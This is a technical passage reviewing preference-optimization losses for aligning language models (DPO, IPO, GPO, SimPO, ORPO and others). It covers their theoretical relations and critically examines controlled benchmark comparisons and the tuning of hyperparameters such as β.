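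Log-odds give heavy weight to small gains near certainty, so raising a response's probability of winning from 98% to 99% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed setting Ψ to the identity function instead, so that the policy maximizes its plain probability of beating a response from μ. At the optimum, ρ then equals the difference between the two responses' average win probabilities, divided by β. They showed that a squared loss on individual labels has the same minimum, which gives the IPO loss in the table. Their main argument for IPO concerns pairs whose labels all favor the same response, a problem that arises from limited data.

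Changing Ψ can therefore change the target, even with unlimited data. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) describes this as a choice of voting rule. DPO corresponds to a rule that fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, and a modified IPO corresponds to a version of the Borda count, which scores each option by how often it beats the others.

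These rules rank the responses in the same order if every pair is equally common, because the best Bradley–Terry fit then reproduces each response's average win probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with four responses in which DPO favours the first, which beats the second 99% of the time, and IPO favours the fourth, which beats each of the others 75% of the time. But with all pairs equally common, DPO's optimum also favours the fourth, so the difference must come from how they sampled the pairs or trained the policies.

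### GPO and the small-margin prediction

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, left the implicit reward alone and generalized the curve. They treated reward learning as binary classification, in which the model has to guess which response won. Statisticians have many loss functions for that problem, and any convex function $f$ with a negative slope at zero gives a preference loss:

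$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big].$$

The logistic loss gives DPO, the squared loss gives IPO, and the hinge loss gives the earlier method SLiC without its imitation term. Tang and colleagues also proved that, as with DPO, the best policy under any loss $f$ is the RLHF optimum for a reward model trained with the same $f$.

Training starts at the reference policy, where ρ is zero for every pair. While βρ stays small, a second-order expansion approximates the loss:

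$$f(\beta\rho)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\rho+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\rho^2.$$

The linear term rewards widening the gap, and the quadratic term penalizes moving away from the reference policy. Completing the square turns the right-hand side into a constant plus a multiple of

$$(\beta'\rho-1)^2,\qquad \beta'=\frac{f''(0)}{|f'(0)|}\,\beta.$$

Near the start of training, every smooth loss curve approximates the IPO loss with a rescaled β. For DPO, the slope at zero is −1/2 and the curvature is 1/4, which gives β′ = β/2. If developers tune β separately for each method, this difference in scale disappears, and methods with the same implicit reward and data should perform about equally well.

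We can check how well this works by finding the gap that minimizes the expected loss on one pair, when people prefer the first response with probability $p$ (greater than one half):

| Curve | Method | $f(z)$ | β′/β | Optimal βρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | DPO | $\log(1+e^{-z})$ | 1/2 | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Savage | new | $1/(1+e^{z})^2$ | 1/2 | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
| Exponential | new | $e^{-z}$ | 1 | $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ |
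| Squared | IPO | $(z-1)^2$ | 1 | $2p-1$ |
| Hinge | SLiC | $\max(0,1-z)$ | 0 | 1 |

The first three curves have the same optimum at every $p$ once β is rescaled, so for a single pair their agreement doesn't depend on the small-margin assumption. IPO's optimum matches theirs only when $p$ is close to one half.

The table also shows why comparing methods at the same β is misleading. Tang and colleagues write the IPO loss with a target gap of 1/β, while Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues use 1/(2β). At equal β and small margins, the first version moves the policy half as far as DPO does, and the second a quarter as far. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) includes a toy problem with three responses and a one-parameter policy. On one dataset, both methods moved the parameter the wrong way, DPO to 0.40 and IPO to 0.10, and IPO scored better (0.97 against 0.90). On another,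 both moved it the right way, DPO to −0.43 and IPO to −0.10, and DPO scored better (1.17 against 1.03). IPO moved the parameter about a quarter as far as DPO each time, which matches the expansion for the second version of IPO at equal β. In both cases, the winner may just have been the method whose effective β happened to suit the data.

Tang and colleagues tested the prediction on summarization, using a large preference model as the judge. Across a sweep of β, the losses reached similar peak performance at similar KL divergences. The squared loss peaked at a β of about 1 and the logistic loss at about 10, a difference in the predicted direction but much larger than the predicted factor of two. The exponential loss should have peaked at the same β as the squared loss, since both have β′ = β, but it peaked with the logistic loss. In a second experiment on human labels, every loss did best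 with β between 0.1 and 1. The results therefore support the similarity in peak performance better than the rescaling rule meant to explain it. The test is also weaker because the derivation and the experiments appeared together.

### Where the approximation stops holding

The expansion depends on βρ being small. When it is 1, the approximate DPO loss is 0.318 and the true loss is 0.313. When it is 4, the approximation gives 0.693, as if the policy had learned nothing, while the true loss is 0.018. The optimal gaps separate in the same way as people's preferences become more decisive:

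| Share preferring the first response | DPO's optimal βρ | IPO's, with β rescaled to match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.96 |
| 100% | no finite value | 2.00 |

Most preference datasets contain one label per pair, so each pair falls in the last row. The approximation then describes early training but not the end point, unless the network generalizes across pairs in a way that keeps the gaps small.

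Pairs can also interact, so a new label can shrink the gap between two responses even when it agrees with their ranking. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) considers three responses, with labels showing that the second beats the first and the third beats the second. If IPO's target gap is 1, it puts the third response 2 above the first. Adding a label showing that the third beats the first shrinks that gap to 4/3, because the new pair's target gap is also 1 and 4/3 is the best compromise among the three targets. In the paper, the same label barely changed the result for a pessimistic version of DPO, which also aims for a fixed ratio on each pair, because its loss rises less steeply beyond the target.

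The argument doesn't apply to the hinge loss, which is a straight line at zero and so has no curvature to act as a penalty. The optimal gap under the hinge loss is 1 whether 51% or 99% of people prefer the first response.

The small-margin prediction doesn't cover SimPO, ORPO and KTO either, but for a different reason. SimPO and ORPO use average log-probabilities, which no choice of β can produce from DPO's total log-ratios. They also have no reference policy, so the gap between the two responses isn't zero at the start of training. KTO doesn't compare the two responses in a pair. If one of these three clearly beats a tuned DPO, that result wouldn't contradict the prediction.

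The argument also doesn't predict that PPO will tie with the offline methods. Tang and colleagues showed that the quadratic penalty in these losses applies to responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty has the same gradient as that quadratic penalty applied to responses drawn from the current policy. The two penalties agree well when the current policy is near the reference policy, but can differ more when it is further away. All the offline curves could therefore tie with one another while PPO does better or worse than all of them.

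### Matching a target gap

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, added another free part, the size of the gap that training should aim for. Their loss is a distance between the implicit reward gap and a target gap taken from an explicit reward $r^\star$:

$$\mathbb{D}\big[\,\beta\rho\;\big\|\;\eta\,r^\star(x,y_w)-\eta\,r^\star(x,y_l)\,\big].$$

The scale η and the distance are free choices. The distance can be the squared difference between the two gaps, or the KL divergence between the preference probabilities obtained by applying the logistic function to each gap. With the KL distance, an infinite target gives DPO, and a finite target gives cDPO, which assumes each label is correct only with probability $c$. At $c=0.9$, the target gap is 2.2. IPO uses the squared distance and a constant target.

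SimPO fits less well. Sun and colleagues recover it only when γ = 0 and the log-probability of each response under the reference policy is proportional to the response's length, and they note that no valid probability distribution meets the second condition. Even if one did, the formulas wouldn't match, because using a reference policy means subtracting an amount from the response's log-probability, while SimPO divides that log-probability by the response's length.

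The framework extends to some reinforcement learning methods. With newly sampled responses and a squared distance, its gradient is the same as that of REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which compares each sampled response's reward with the average reward of the others. Sun and colleagues could not connect the framework to PPO, which assigns credit to individual tokens.

Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, sort methods by preference model, form of regularization, and whether the data are online or offline. DPO, for example, combines Bradley–Terry, an implicit KL penalty and offline data. They describe DPO, IPO, KTO, SimPO, ORPO and others as special cases of ΨPO. However, their version of ΨPO is Tang and colleagues' formula, which applies a convex function to the implicit reward gap, whereas the original ΨPO of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues applies Ψ to a preference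 probability. Raheja and Pochhi's theorem on the special cases covers only DPO, IPO and SLiC. The formula requires paired preferences and a reference policy, so it doesn't cover KTO, which uses unpaired labels, or SimPO, which has no reference policy.

### Certifying that two objectives are the same

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) uses an algorithm called Opal to try to determine whether two losses are equivalent. Opal breaks a loss defined on the margin between two responses into three operations: adding a score to each response, multiplying the margin by a weight, and applying a monotone function. A loss is reducible if the added terms are differences between scores, the weight depends only on the prompt, and the function is strictly monotone. Opal then merges the operations into a canonical form, with the scores centred on zero, and two losses count as equivalent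 if their forms match.

When a loss isn't reducible, Opal returns a witness, a small example that anyone can check. A witness can be a cycle of three responses whose margins don't add up to zero, or a pair whose weight changes with its surroundings. Gaikwad gives one for GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, which divides rewards by their spread within a group of samples. Two responses with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 have a margin of 2.0 if they make up the whole group, but about 0.9 if the group also contains responses with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2, which can't happen with a reducible loss.

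Opal reduces 25 of 33 methods to 14 canonical forms, and ten of those methods, including DPO, share one form. Gaikwad advises choosing among equivalent methods by implementation and numerical stability, and not expecting their final performance to differ.

Some of these certificates are doubtful. Opal puts cDPO in the same class as DPO, and Gaikwad says that equivalent methods share a global optimum. But with one label per pair, DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap widens, while cDPO's is lowest at a gap of 2.2 when $c=0.9$. SimPO and ORPO also share a class, but their objectives differ, even before counting ORPO's imitation term. They agree on which response in a pair is ahead, but can disagree on which pair has the larger margin. If one pair has average token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and another has 0.9 and 0.75, SimPO's margin is larger for the first pair (a ratio of 1.25 against 1.2)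 and ORPO's is larger for the second (an odds ratio of 3 against 1.5).

Even a correct certificate would cover only the objective. Gaikwad acknowledges that equivalent losses can have gradients of different sizes, respond differently to limited data and lead training to different parameters. Opal also labels PPO "irreducible", but only because PPO has no pairwise margin to analyse, so the label is not evidence about whether PPO and DPO share an optimum.

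### Why containing every method predicts no winner

A formula that becomes DPO with one loss function and IPO with another is compatible with either method performing better. We could explain a better result for IPO by saying that its squared loss stops the policy from drifting, or a better result for DPO by saying that the same loss constrains the policy too much. Each additional part of the formula that can vary adds another possible explanation.

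Raheja and Pochhi call their taxonomy "predictive" and say that failures come from specific combinations of choices. Their introduction attributes mode collapse, a loss of diversity in a model's responses, to KL penalties that are too strong. Later, they give a theorem in which removing the penalty makes the policy collapse onto a single response. If both too much and too little regularization can cause collapse, we can't use the regularization axis to predict it without a numerical value for the regularization strength.

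The frameworks also group methods differently. Tang and colleagues group DPO with SLiC. Ethayarajh and colleagues define a family of "human-aware losses" that includes DPO and PPO's clipped loss but excludes SLiC. Sun and colleagues derive DPO and RLOO from one formula, while Gaikwad certifies that the two differ. These claims are compatible because methods in the same family can have different optima. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no loss in their family is best in every setting.

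The ΨPO framework does exclude at least one method. *MallowsPO* (2024) lets the relation between reward and preference vary with the prompt, and proves that no single Ψ reproduces the resulting method. But ΨPO doesn't rule out any ranking of methods by performance.

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that the frameworks show experimenters what to vary. Two published methods often differ in curve, data and reward source at once, and a common formula lets experimenters change one at a time. Sun and colleagues used theirs this way on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, with a large reward model as the true judge. They started with the logistic distance and raised the number of offline responses per prompt from two to four, but the win rate over the starting model stayed at 81%. Sampling the four responses online raised it to 85.5%. Replacing the true judge with a reward model learned from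 the preference data then lowered it to 52.2%.

These results are useful, and the formula helped produce them, but it didn't predict any of them. It also gave no reason to expect the squared distance to do worse offline than the logistic one, which happened at both model sizes.

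## Controlled comparisons of the loss functions

The small-margin argument predicts that losses with the same implicit reward, such as DPO's and IPO's, will perform about equally well once developers tune β separately for each. But papers that introduce a new loss usually report a clear gain over DPO. These gains are hard to interpret because the researchers who propose a loss also choose the starting model, the data and how thoroughly to tune the settings. Two later studies ran many methods in a single codebase. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the settings for each method, while Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained most methods with shared settings.

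### Eight methods at their best settings

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared four pairwise losses with four pointwise ones. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (without its imitation term) all work this way. A pointwise loss has a separate term for each response:

| Method | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|
| ASFT | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ |
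| NCA | $-\log\sigma(\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-\beta r_l)$ |
| APO-Zero | $-\sigma(\beta r_w)+\sigma(\beta r_l)$ |
| Cal-DPO | $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)+\big(r_w-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2+\big(r_l+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$ |

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. For ASFT the score is the log-odds of the average token probability, as in ORPO. For the other three it is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy.

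In the chat experiments, every run started from a model fine-tuned on about 208,000 UltraChat conversations and then used about 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each method, most of them with three or four learning rates. ORPO and ASFT originally had no β, so the team added one that multiplies the log-odds. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on TL;DR summarization by 43.4 points and ORPO's by 7.0. Leaving β at its default can therefore lower a method's win rate by more than any published gap between these losses.

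With each method at its best settings, the results (in %) were:

| Method | Loss | TL;DR, Llama 3B | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled), Llama 8B | ArenaHard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 26.8 | 19.0 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 28.2 | 19.1 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 27.7 | 21.5 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
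| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 28.3 | 20.9 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 23.2 | 17.3 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 23.2 | 15.1 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 23.2 | 15.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 20.8 | 13.5 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The mathematics columns average six benchmarks, including GSM8K and a 500-problem sample of MATH. On summarization, only ASFT differs noticeably from the other methods. It scores 4 points below DPO, which is only about twice the standard error for two samples of 500 summaries. On AlpacaEval 2, the four pairwise methods score within 1.5 points of one another on the 8B model, and all four score well above the pointwise methods. Each AlpacaEval 2 score has a standard error of about 0.8.

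To test this grouping, Gorbatovski and colleagues calculated how many of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four would produce as large a gap. When every pairwise method beats every pointwise one, only the actual split does, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. On the 8B model, the p-value was this low for AlpacaEval 2 win rates (both length-controlled and raw), ArenaHard, and a small benchmark called MT-Bench. These four results aren't independent, since they all come from the same eight models.

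The choice of settings doesn't seem to explain the gap. Reporting each method's best run favours methods with more attempts, but on the 8B model SimPO was run with seven values of β at a single learning rate, while NCA was run with nine values at four learning rates. Every pairwise method also stays ahead when each method's three best runs are averaged. Averaging does weaken the case for ranking ORPO first, because its three best runs average 25.7%, while its single best run scored 28.3%.

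The pattern also held on Mistral 7B and Qwen 14B, but not on Qwen 7B, where SimPO fell below two of the pointwise methods. The cleanest evidence comes from an extra experiment on the two Qwen models. Gorbatovski and colleagues put two scores from other papers, AlphaPO's and one based on the forward KL divergence, into both a pairwise and a pointwise loss, so that only the form of the loss changed. The pairwise version did better in all four comparisons, by 0.2 and 0.3 points at 7B and by 2.4 and 0.9 points at 14B.

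### Prompt-specific bias

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt-specific bias, the average score that a model gives to all the responses to a prompt. Adding the same amount to both scores in a pair changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. Suppose β is 1, the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, so the model already ranks them correctly. Lowering both scores by 2 doesn't change the difference between them, so the pairwise logistic loss stays at 0.13, while the ASFT loss falls from 1.36 to 0.63.

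Pointwise training therefore partly adjusts the level of the scores. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that this uses up capacity the model needs for pairs it still misranks. They expect the gap to be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because a model can't correct the bias anyway if the task is too hard for it, and a model with spare capacity can both adjust the level and fix the misranked pairs.

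They tested this on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, which learned to rank artificial pairs. When the data had no bias, all the losses reached the same accuracy. They then added 0.9 to both scores for half the prompts. Pointwise training removed more of this bias than pairwise training did. It was less accurate in networks with three hidden units but caught up in those with more than four. On the real 8B models, pairwise training also left more prompt-specific bias. The 3B results were mixed.

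The mechanism works in the toy experiment, but it is less clear that it explains the results for real models. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that pointwise losses usually create an incentive to shift both scores together, but they don't calculate how strong it is. We can estimate this for Cal-DPO, whose best β on the 8B model was 0.0003. At that value, the squared terms pull the chosen log-ratio towards 1,667 and the rejected one towards −1,667. If the current log-ratios are −50 and −150, the gradient moves each score away from the other at a rate of 3,233 and moves both upward at a rate of 200, only about 6% as fast. With these numbers Cal-DPO is almost a pairwise loss, yet it finished 3.6 points behind DPO. The small shift may add up over training, or the gap may have another cause, such as the fact that Cal-DPO's gradient hardly shrinks on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

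The claim that the gap disappears on the 3B chat task is also doubtful. Two of the four measures, raw win rate and ArenaHard, also reached the minimum p-value of 0.014. The differences in points were small, but the scores were also low. On ArenaHard, IPO scored 6.8% and NCA 5.1% on the 3B model, compared with 19.1% and 15.1% on the 8B model. IPO's odds of winning were about a third higher than NCA's in both cases. A stronger test of the hypothesis would use larger models on the same chat data, where pointwise losses should eventually catch up if it is correct.

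### Does a bound on the loss predict a worse result?

Gorbatovski and colleagues offer a separate explanation for ASFT's low scores. With $p_w$ and $p_l$ for the average token probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and without the imitation terms, they show that

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{ASFT}}+\log\big(p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\big).$$

The expression inside the logarithm is never more than 1, so ASFT's loss is always at least as large as ORPO's. The paper concludes that ASFT's worse performance agrees with the theory, since ASFT optimizes only an upper bound on ORPO's loss.

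This doesn't follow. ORPO's loss plus 1 is also an upper bound on ORPO's loss, and minimizing it produces exactly the same policy as ORPO. The inequality doesn't determine which policies a loss favours, and that is what matters. For example, a policy with $p_w=0.5$ and $p_l=0.4$ and another with $p_w=0.4$ and $p_l=0.25$ both have an ASFT loss of 1.20, but their ORPO losses are 0.51 and 0.41. To say which loss is better, we would need to know which policy writes better answers. Gorbatovski and colleagues also remark that minimizing ASFT's loss minimizes ORPO's. If that were true in general, it would be a reason to expect ASFT to do as well as ORPO.

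### Twenty variants with five seeds each

Li worked with exact answers instead of a judge. The models were Qwen 2.5 Instruct models, the preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K's training problems, and the main measure was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. In the largest experiment, Li trained a 1.5B model with DPO and 19 other methods, five times each. Some of the results were:

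| Method | Mean accuracy | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5% | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7% | −8.1 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2% | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

Nineteen comparisons will produce about one p-value below 0.05 by chance. Li therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, lowering it to 0.0026. By this standard, only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it did worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function yields negligible gains of about one point.

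Five runs per method are too few to support this conclusion. Li states that they give an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but DPO's runs had a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If another method varied as much, it would have to score about 6 points higher than DPO to pass the corrected threshold, and it would need a true advantage of about 8 points to pass 80% of the time. ORPO's 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 7 points above DPO, so its improvement could be useful or very small.

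Four of the 19 p-values are also below 0.05, more than chance would usually produce. ORPO and DPOP both add a term that helps keep the probability of the chosen response high, and plain supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions beat DPO by 5 points on this model. Imitating good solutions may have helped here, though this explanation is post hoc.

A bug in the training code adds to the uncertainty. The data shuffler didn't use the random seed, so runs of the offline methods that should have differed were identical. Li fixed this and retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The methods ranked in the same order, although SimPO's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 38.7%. IPO's worst result (52.0%) beat DPO's best (49.6%) by 2.4 points, which doesn't fit a one-point effect.

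It isn't clear how much the fault affected the 100 runs in the main experiment. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods had byte-identical final losses across all five seeds. Yet every method in Li's results has some spread in accuracy, while identical models with deterministic decoding should score the same.

### SimPO's reversal between 1.5B and 7B

In Li's comparison of five offline methods, SimPO came last at 1.5B parameters and first at 7B. Li's main figures use strict matching, which requires the answer in a set format. Flexible matching also accepts other formats.

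| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

The evidence for Li's advice to prefer SimPO for models of 7B and above is weak. SimPO's lead over DPO at 7B under strict matching is 26 problems out of 1,319, about 1.4 standard errors. The repeated runs at 7B have a standard deviation of zero, so the seeding fault probably affected them and each figure amounts to one training run. Under flexible matching, SimPO is 4 points behind DPO. Li takes SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of very well-formatted answers. But flexible matching should accept those too, so it must have extracted a different number from some outputs, such as one written after the answer.

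The 3B results are even weaker evidence about the losses. The untrained 3B model scored 10.7% with strict matching and 62.9% with flexible matching. After supervised fine-tuning, DPO or SimPO, its flexible score was much lower, between 41% and 44%, although two of the three methods improved its strict score. Li attributes about 50 points of accuracy to model scale, but this estimate relies on strict scores, and the base model's jump from 10.7% at 3B to 75.8% at 7B must be partly due to formatting.

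The 7B runs also used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Li argues that LoRA can't explain the reversal because it made no difference at 3B. However, two of the three LoRA scores at 3B match the original full-training scores exactly, at 18.04% and 6.90%. This is surprising for two different training procedures, and may mean the runs differed less than Li intended.

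### Can the shared settings explain SimPO's low score?

Li says the 20 variants used their published default settings, but lists β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5 for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. SimPO scored almost the same in Li's two experiments at 1.5B, so both experiments probably used the listed values.

The difference matters because γ/β sets the target gap between the two responses' average log-probabilities in SimPO's loss. Meng and colleagues used ratios between 0.12 and 0.8. Li's ratio is 5, which means the chosen response's tokens should be on average about 148 times as probable as the rejected one's. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rejected response's average token probability would have to fall below 0.7%. Training therefore keeps widening the gap long after the model ranks the pair correctly. Meng and colleagues found that raising γ lowers the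 likelihood of chosen responses and, beyond some point, makes the model's answers worse.

In the tuned mathematics experiments, Gorbatovski and colleagues found that SimPO worked best with β = 20, 200 times Li's value. Even then, SimPO scored only 78.9% on GSM8K at 7B, the lowest of the eight methods, while DPO scored 83.0%. Bad settings probably explain much of the 11.5-point deficit in Li's study, but SimPO also seems weaker on mathematics than on chat. The settings don't explain the reversal, since Li used the same ones at 7B. Rerunning the 1.5B experiment with a ratio of about 0.5 would show how much of the deficit comes from tuning.

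### The online result

Li also trained the 1.5B model with an online version of GRPO, which learns from fresh samples. It reached 58.0%, ahead of supervised fine-tuning at 54.4% and DPO at 49.1%. This result doesn't contradict the theorem that RLHF and DPO return the same policy, because Li set the weight on the KL penalty to zero, which gave the online method a different objective from the one the theorem assumes. Li never states the reward but credits the gain to the model producing enough correct solutions, which suggests that the model was rewarded for correct answers. If so, the online method had every new sample checked, while DPO had only a fixed set of pairs. Trials of PPO with a learned reward model come closer to testing the theorem.

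Online training didn't guarantee a good result either. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2% on the same model, both below DPO. On the harder MATH benchmark, the successful version and DPO nearly tied, at 26.6% and 26.5%. Li interprets such ties as evidence that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the training task. But all the models were trained on GSM8K, and methods will tie on any benchmark where training changes little. On three general benchmarks, the models' averages stayed close to the untrained model's 59.3%.

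### The gains claimed for SimPO

Meng and colleagues compared SimPO with DPO in four settings. SimPO led by 3.8 to 6.4 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 7.5 points on ArenaHard. They tuned the competing methods and warned that earlier papers may have neglected this. But they tried 48 combinations of hyperparameters for SimPO and 12 for DPO, and they didn't try low enough values of β for DPO or IPO. Their smallest value for either was 0.01. Gorbatovski and colleagues searched lower and found that the best values on the 8B model were 0.003 for DPO and 0.001 for IPO.

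Both groups fine-tuned a Llama 8B base model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback. Their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

| Method | Meng and colleagues | Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 28.3% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 27.7% |

The scores aren't directly comparable, because Gorbatovski and colleagues used the newer Llama 3.1 and their fine-tuned model started about 4 points higher. But SimPO gained only 6 points between the two studies, while DPO gained 9, IPO 14 and ORPO 16. On Mistral 7B, where the fine-tuned model started slightly lower in the later study, SimPO rose from 21.5% to 23.1%, while IPO rose from 11.8% to 24.5%. SimPO's early lead seems to have come largely from weak settings for its competitors. Yang and colleagues also found that SimPO led DPO by only 0.8 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct,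 instead of 4.4.

Part of SimPO's advantage in the original experiments also came from its extra margin setting, γ. On Mistral-Base, setting γ to zero reduced SimPO's score from 21.5% to 16.8%, only 1.7 points ahead of DPO. On Mistral-Instruct, the same change reduced its 5.3-point lead by only 1.2 points, so the length-normalized reward may itself help there.

Other methods did no better under independent testing. Meng and colleagues tried seven more alternatives to DPO, including IPO, KTO and ORPO. Only R-DPO, which adds a penalty to discourage long answers, beat DPO on length-controlled win rate in any of the four settings. According to Gorbatovski and colleagues, claims that SimPO, Cal-DPO and ASFT were best often depended on details of the setup. In their tuned runs on the 8B model, Cal-DPO scored 3.6 points below DPO and ASFT scored 6.0 points below it.

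### Length, judges and data

How a benchmark treats answer length can also change a ranking. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO's lead over DPO was 9.9 points in raw win rate but 5.3 after length control. Contrastive preference optimization, an older method unrelated to the constrained version by Yang and colleagues, beat SimPO on ArenaHard in the same setting by 22.6% to 21.0%. Meng and colleagues point out that its answers were on average 50% longer, which ArenaHard doesn't penalize. With length control on AlpacaEval 2, the older method lost to SimPO by 23.8% to 32.1%.

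After tuning, the ranking still depends on the benchmark. On Mistral 7B, Gorbatovski and colleagues measured IPO 1.5 points ahead of SimPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, but SimPO 6.4 points ahead on ArenaHard, with intervals that don't overlap. Length control raised IPO's score and left SimPO's about the same, which suggests that the SimPO model's answers were longer.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses doesn't seem to come from one judge's preferences. When Gorbatovski and colleagues used Kimi K2.5 to grade MT-Bench, all four pairwise methods again beat the pointwise ones on the 8B model. But exact-answer tests can reverse the order within a group. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-Base models on general chat data and tested them on GSM8K. SimPO had beaten ORPO on both AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, but on GSM8K it scored 22.2% and ORPO scored 42.2%. The model had scored 28.1%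 before preference training, so SimPO made it worse at math.

The choice of preference pairs can matter as much as the loss. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) kept the prompts fixed and varied how it selected two responses from a pool written by 30 models. Selecting pairs with a large predicted difference in quality matched or beat earlier selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Pairing answers from a large and a small Qwen model worked well for DPO but not for training reward models. A comparison of DPO with RLHF on one dataset may therefore favour whichever method suits the pairs.

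*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about adapting models to individual users. If developers select preference pairs by likelihood alone, DPO's loss can improve while the model's writing becomes less suited to the user.

The amount of prior supervised fine-tuning can also change how the methods rank. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that DPO and IPO did best when the models were fine-tuned on 1% to 5% of UltraChat, and that at 3% the usually weak ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. With 10% or more, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. These runs reused settings tuned on the full dataset, so some methods may have done badly with little data only because the settings didn't suit it.

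### How well the predicted near-tie holds

The tuned experiments comparing DPO and IPO are a good test of the small-margin argument because Tang and colleagues published the argument in 2024 and a different group ran the experiments. The two methods differed by 0.2 points on summarization, 0.2 on the 3B chat model, 1.4 on the 8B chat model, and at most 0.5 on either mathematics average. None of these gaps is large compared with the noise, and neither method won consistently.

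The argument also predicts how the best settings should be related. With the version of IPO that Gorbatovski and colleagues used, IPO's best β should be a quarter of DPO's:

| Experiment | DPO's best β | Predicted for IPO | IPO's best β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, summarization | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.005 |
| Llama 3B, chat | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.001 |
| Llama 8B, chat | 0.003 | 0.00075 | 0.001 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.001 |
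| Qwen 7B, mathematics | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Qwen 14B, mathematics | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.005 |

The prediction is within a factor of 2.5 every time, about as close as such a coarse set of trial values allows. The tuned learning rates differ between the methods, so the comparison is less exact than it looks, but it supports the rescaling rule better than Tang and colleagues' experiments did. The approximation may also have held for much of training, since at β = 0.003 even a gap of 100 nats between the two log-ratios gives a βρ of only 0.3.

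Li's three-point gap between IPO and DPO doesn't contradict this, because both methods used β = 0.1 and so had different targets.

SimPO and ORPO also came close to DPO on the 8B chat model, but the small-margin argument doesn't cover them, so this is an experimental finding. It has exceptions, such as SimPO's lower accuracy on mathematics and its lead over IPO on ArenaHard with Mistral. The argument also doesn't predict the gap between pairwise and pointwise losses, because it covers only losses that depend on the difference between the two log-ratios.

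## What limited data does to the predicted optimum

The near-tie between DPO and IPO is hard to reconcile with the argument for IPO. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed IPO to correct a fault in DPO that should appear whenever a dataset has only one label per pair, as most do.

### One label per pair

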